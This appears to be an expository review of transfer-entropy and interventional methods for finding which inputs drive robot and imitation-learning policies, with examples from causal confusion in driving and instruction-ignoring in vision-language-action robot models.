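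The robot Strider used a simulated sense of taste to learn which colour of block to approach, and its transfer scores changed because this learning changed its controller. In one experiment, red blocks were rewarding at first, and transfer from the red sensors to the head's motors peaked at 0.449 bits. After the researchers made blue blocks rewarding instead, transfer from the red sensors fell and transfer from the blue sensors rose to a peak of 0.412 bits.

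Lungarella and Sporns varied the layout of light sensors on the simulated retina of the robot Madame. Layouts that magnified the centre of the image more strongly gave higher transfer between sensors and wheels in both directions, although the robot's behaviour stayed broadly the same. Transfer from wheels to sensors was always higher than transfer from sensors to wheels, but this doesn't show that movement affected vision more than the reverse, because the scores used one pixel at a time. A single pixel contains little information about the position of a patch within the whole image, which is what the controller uses, while a turn of the wheels can shift every pixel.

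The directions of transfer are more certain than the amounts. Lungarella and Sporns sorted the values into eight levels, and Roboto's runs lasted 1,000 steps. If all levels were equally common, an estimate from plain counts would have a bias of about 0.28 bits, nearly as large as Roboto's highest score. Lungarella and Sporns instead used a smoothed estimate and found no transfer at delays where the supposed cause came too late to have an effect, which suggests that the actual bias was much smaller.

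### Simulated agents with known wiring

In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020) checked transfer entropy against the wiring of artificial brains. Each brain had 16 on-off neurons connected by two-input logic gates. Simulated evolution produced 98 brains that detected motion perfectly and 71 that located sounds perfectly. The researchers recorded every neuron without noise in every trial of the task, then compared the transfer entropy between each pair of neurons with the links they had worked out from the gates.

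| Task | Real links found | False-alarm rate | Correct links per brain | False links per brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detection | 73.1% | 7.7% | 6.8 | 19.0 |
| Sound location | 78.7% | 18.5% | 10.1 | 45.1 |

Most of the links that transfer entropy indicated did not exist. The false-alarm rates look low only because they are shares of the unlinked pairs of neurons, which are so common that even a small share of them outnumbers the real links. Some false links ran in the opposite direction to real ones, which can happen when signals are periodic. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute the missed links to gates such as exclusive-or.

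They counted every score above zero as a link, which is a lenient threshold for so little data. Each brain provided only 64 snapshots for motion detection and 20 for sound location. Repeating the trials would not have helped, because these brains respond identically each time.

These brains received fixed sequences of inputs that their outputs could not change. In *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo (2017) studied a simulated agent that moved sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines, so each movement changed what its seven distance sensors detected. They estimated a separate network of transfer entropies for each of 48 trials. In the best agent, networks from circle trials tended to resemble one another, as did those from line trials. The wiring was the same in every trial, so differences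 between trials reflect how the agent used its connections.

### Better prediction and worse driving

Robots and self-driving cars are often trained by imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert observed. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate a danger of this method with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that receives the light as an input can predict the expert's braking well, because a driver who is braking usually continues to brake. When the policy drives the car, it may not brake until the light comes on.

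De Haan and colleagues illustrated the idea with the brake light and tested it on five simulated control tasks, including a hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained two policies on the same demonstrations with the same type of network. One policy also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a number in a corner of the screen. The other received random noise in its place or, in the games, the unaltered images.

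Two policies, one that received the previous action as an input and one that did not, predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The policy without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. The policy with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy with the previous action played worse than the other policy, even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

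For driving, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out expert data | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

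The first row may show a different kind of loss, because perplexity as usually defined can't be below 1 for a choice among discrete actions, but lower is better either way. The past positions improved prediction, yet the policy that used them drove about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues think the policy relied on clues to its own past actions, which is plausible, but the driving results don't test this directly.

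*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* also describes a remedy based on intervention. The researchers trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs, then ran it with different subsets and used the rewards to decide which inputs to keep. In the two simplest tasks, tens of runs were enough to identify the true causes of the expert's actions and discard the previous action as an input. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) instead targets the previous action and needs no further runs during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues choose the state in which each run starts and use the results to decide which inputs to hide.

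### The expert's reasons and the policy's

A score calculated on expert data describes the expert, because the expert's actions are the target. It shows which inputs predict those actions, which may differ from the inputs that caused them. For example, the brake light may predict braking, but switching it on by hand would not make the expert brake. To score the trained policy, the target has to be the policy's own actions, and the auditor should preferably change the policy's inputs while it drives.

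A slow input shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the road is either clear or blocked, each half of the time, and changes with probability 0.01 per step. The expert brakes whenever it is blocked, and the brake light shows the previous action. The light then matches the expert's present action on 99% of steps and gives 0.919 bits about it. For someone who knows the previous action, the road adds only

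H(0.01) = 0.081 bits per step

A policy that copies the road behaves exactly like the expert and has the same score, 0.081 bits. If the auditor randomised the road at every step, the road would provide a full bit about each action. Transfer entropy, which leaves out the present input, would be 0, because the road's previous state equals the previous action. The alternating input in the small logic systems is a similar case.

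A policy that only repeats its previous action ignores the road, so the road correctly scores 0. This policy agrees with the expert on 99% of steps in the demonstrations, but if it starts without braking, it never brakes and hits every obstacle. On expert data, the road's score for this policy is 0.081 bits lower than for a safe driver.

A policy that brakes only when the light is on would behave the same way. In a log of its own driving, the light would always be off, so it would score 0, even though switching it on by hand would make the car brake.

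Conditioning on past actions causes this drop, since the road would score 1 bit without it. Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017) prove a more general result in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. If a policy uses only the present state and its last n actions, conditioning on additional past actions beyond those n cannot increase the information from state to action. Here n is 0, so an analyst measuring influence should leave out the previous action, as with the alternating input.

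The score also depends on how often the log records the input and action:

| Steps between records | Bits per record | Bits per original step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.441 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.987 | 0.010 |

With longer gaps between records, the last recorded action predicts the present one less well, so the input's score per record approaches the full bit even though the policy has not changed. A score per step is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling rate, and scores from two systems sampled at different rates are hard to compare.

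Recording less often does not always solve the problem, because a log of 1,000 steps contains only about ten changes of the road at any sampling rate, and those changes provide nearly all the evidence about whether the policy responds. A long gap between recordings also leaves time for an action to change the input and for the new input to change the next action, which makes the direction of influence harder to identify. Lungarella and Sporns recommend matching the time step to the speed of the behaviour, and they used the interval at which their robots sensed and moved. An auditor who can run the policy can instead change the input more often.

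### Images and instructions in robot policies

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction and return movements. Their training data often contain only one task per scene, so the image reveals the instruction. As Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out, this limits how much the instruction can add:

I(instruction ; action | image) ≤ H(instruction | image)

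The score is 0 if each scene has one instruction, and can reach 3.32 bits if ten instructions are equally common in the same scene. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) derives from this that a policy can ignore the instruction during training and raise its loss by no more than this limit.

When each scene has a single task, a policy that would follow any instruction can behave identically to one that would ignore them all. A score of 0 does not show which one the training produced, so Lian and colleagues go too far in concluding that such data prevent a model from learning to depend on the instruction.

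Researchers trained one policy on images alone and another on images and instructions. On expert demonstrations, the loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. This comparison is observational, like Granger's, and the gap looks modest. Running the policies showed that instructions mattered most when the same scene appeared with several tasks. On the task set with this property in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, the image-only policy succeeded in 9.8% of runs, compared with 97.4% for the full policy. On the other three task sets, the image-only policy succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of runs.

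These results show which tasks require an instruction, but not whether a policy trained with instructions uses them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the instructions given to three trained policies. They first removed the instruction from ordinary LIBERO tasks, then kept the scene layouts and gave instructions for 50 other feasible tasks, some with unfamiliar objects. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot completed a task.

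| Policy | Original instruction | No instruction | New instruction: completed the new task | New instruction: completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π₀.₅ | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The last column is the strongest evidence that the image overrode the instruction. A robot might fail at a new task because it never learned the movements, but that would not explain why it carried out the old task instead. Removing the old task's object from one group of scenes raised average success on the new instructions from 20% to 40%.

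Removing the instruction, like blanking an image, is a less reliable test than substituting a realistic alternative. On long tasks, π₀ completed the original task in 15.6% of runs without an instruction, but in 63.1% when given an instruction for something else. The empty instruction probably disrupted the policy, so the drop from 94.2% to 18.5% overstates how much π₀ relied on the content of its instructions.

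The instruction did have some influence. Fang and colleagues amplified the difference between the movements π₀.₅ chose with the instruction and those a separate image-only policy chose, and success on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) looked for the source of the problem inside such policies by blocking attention, which is also an intervention. In early layers, visual features associated with a familiar task pushed the policies' internal representations of the action towards that task. Later layers corrected this in some models but not others.

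Instructions can also override images. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies that associate an instruction with a familiar location from training, so the robot arm may reach there even after the object has moved. To detect this, an auditor also has to move the object while keeping the instruction the same. If only the instruction changes and the objects stay in their usual places, the robot might appear to obey every instruction.
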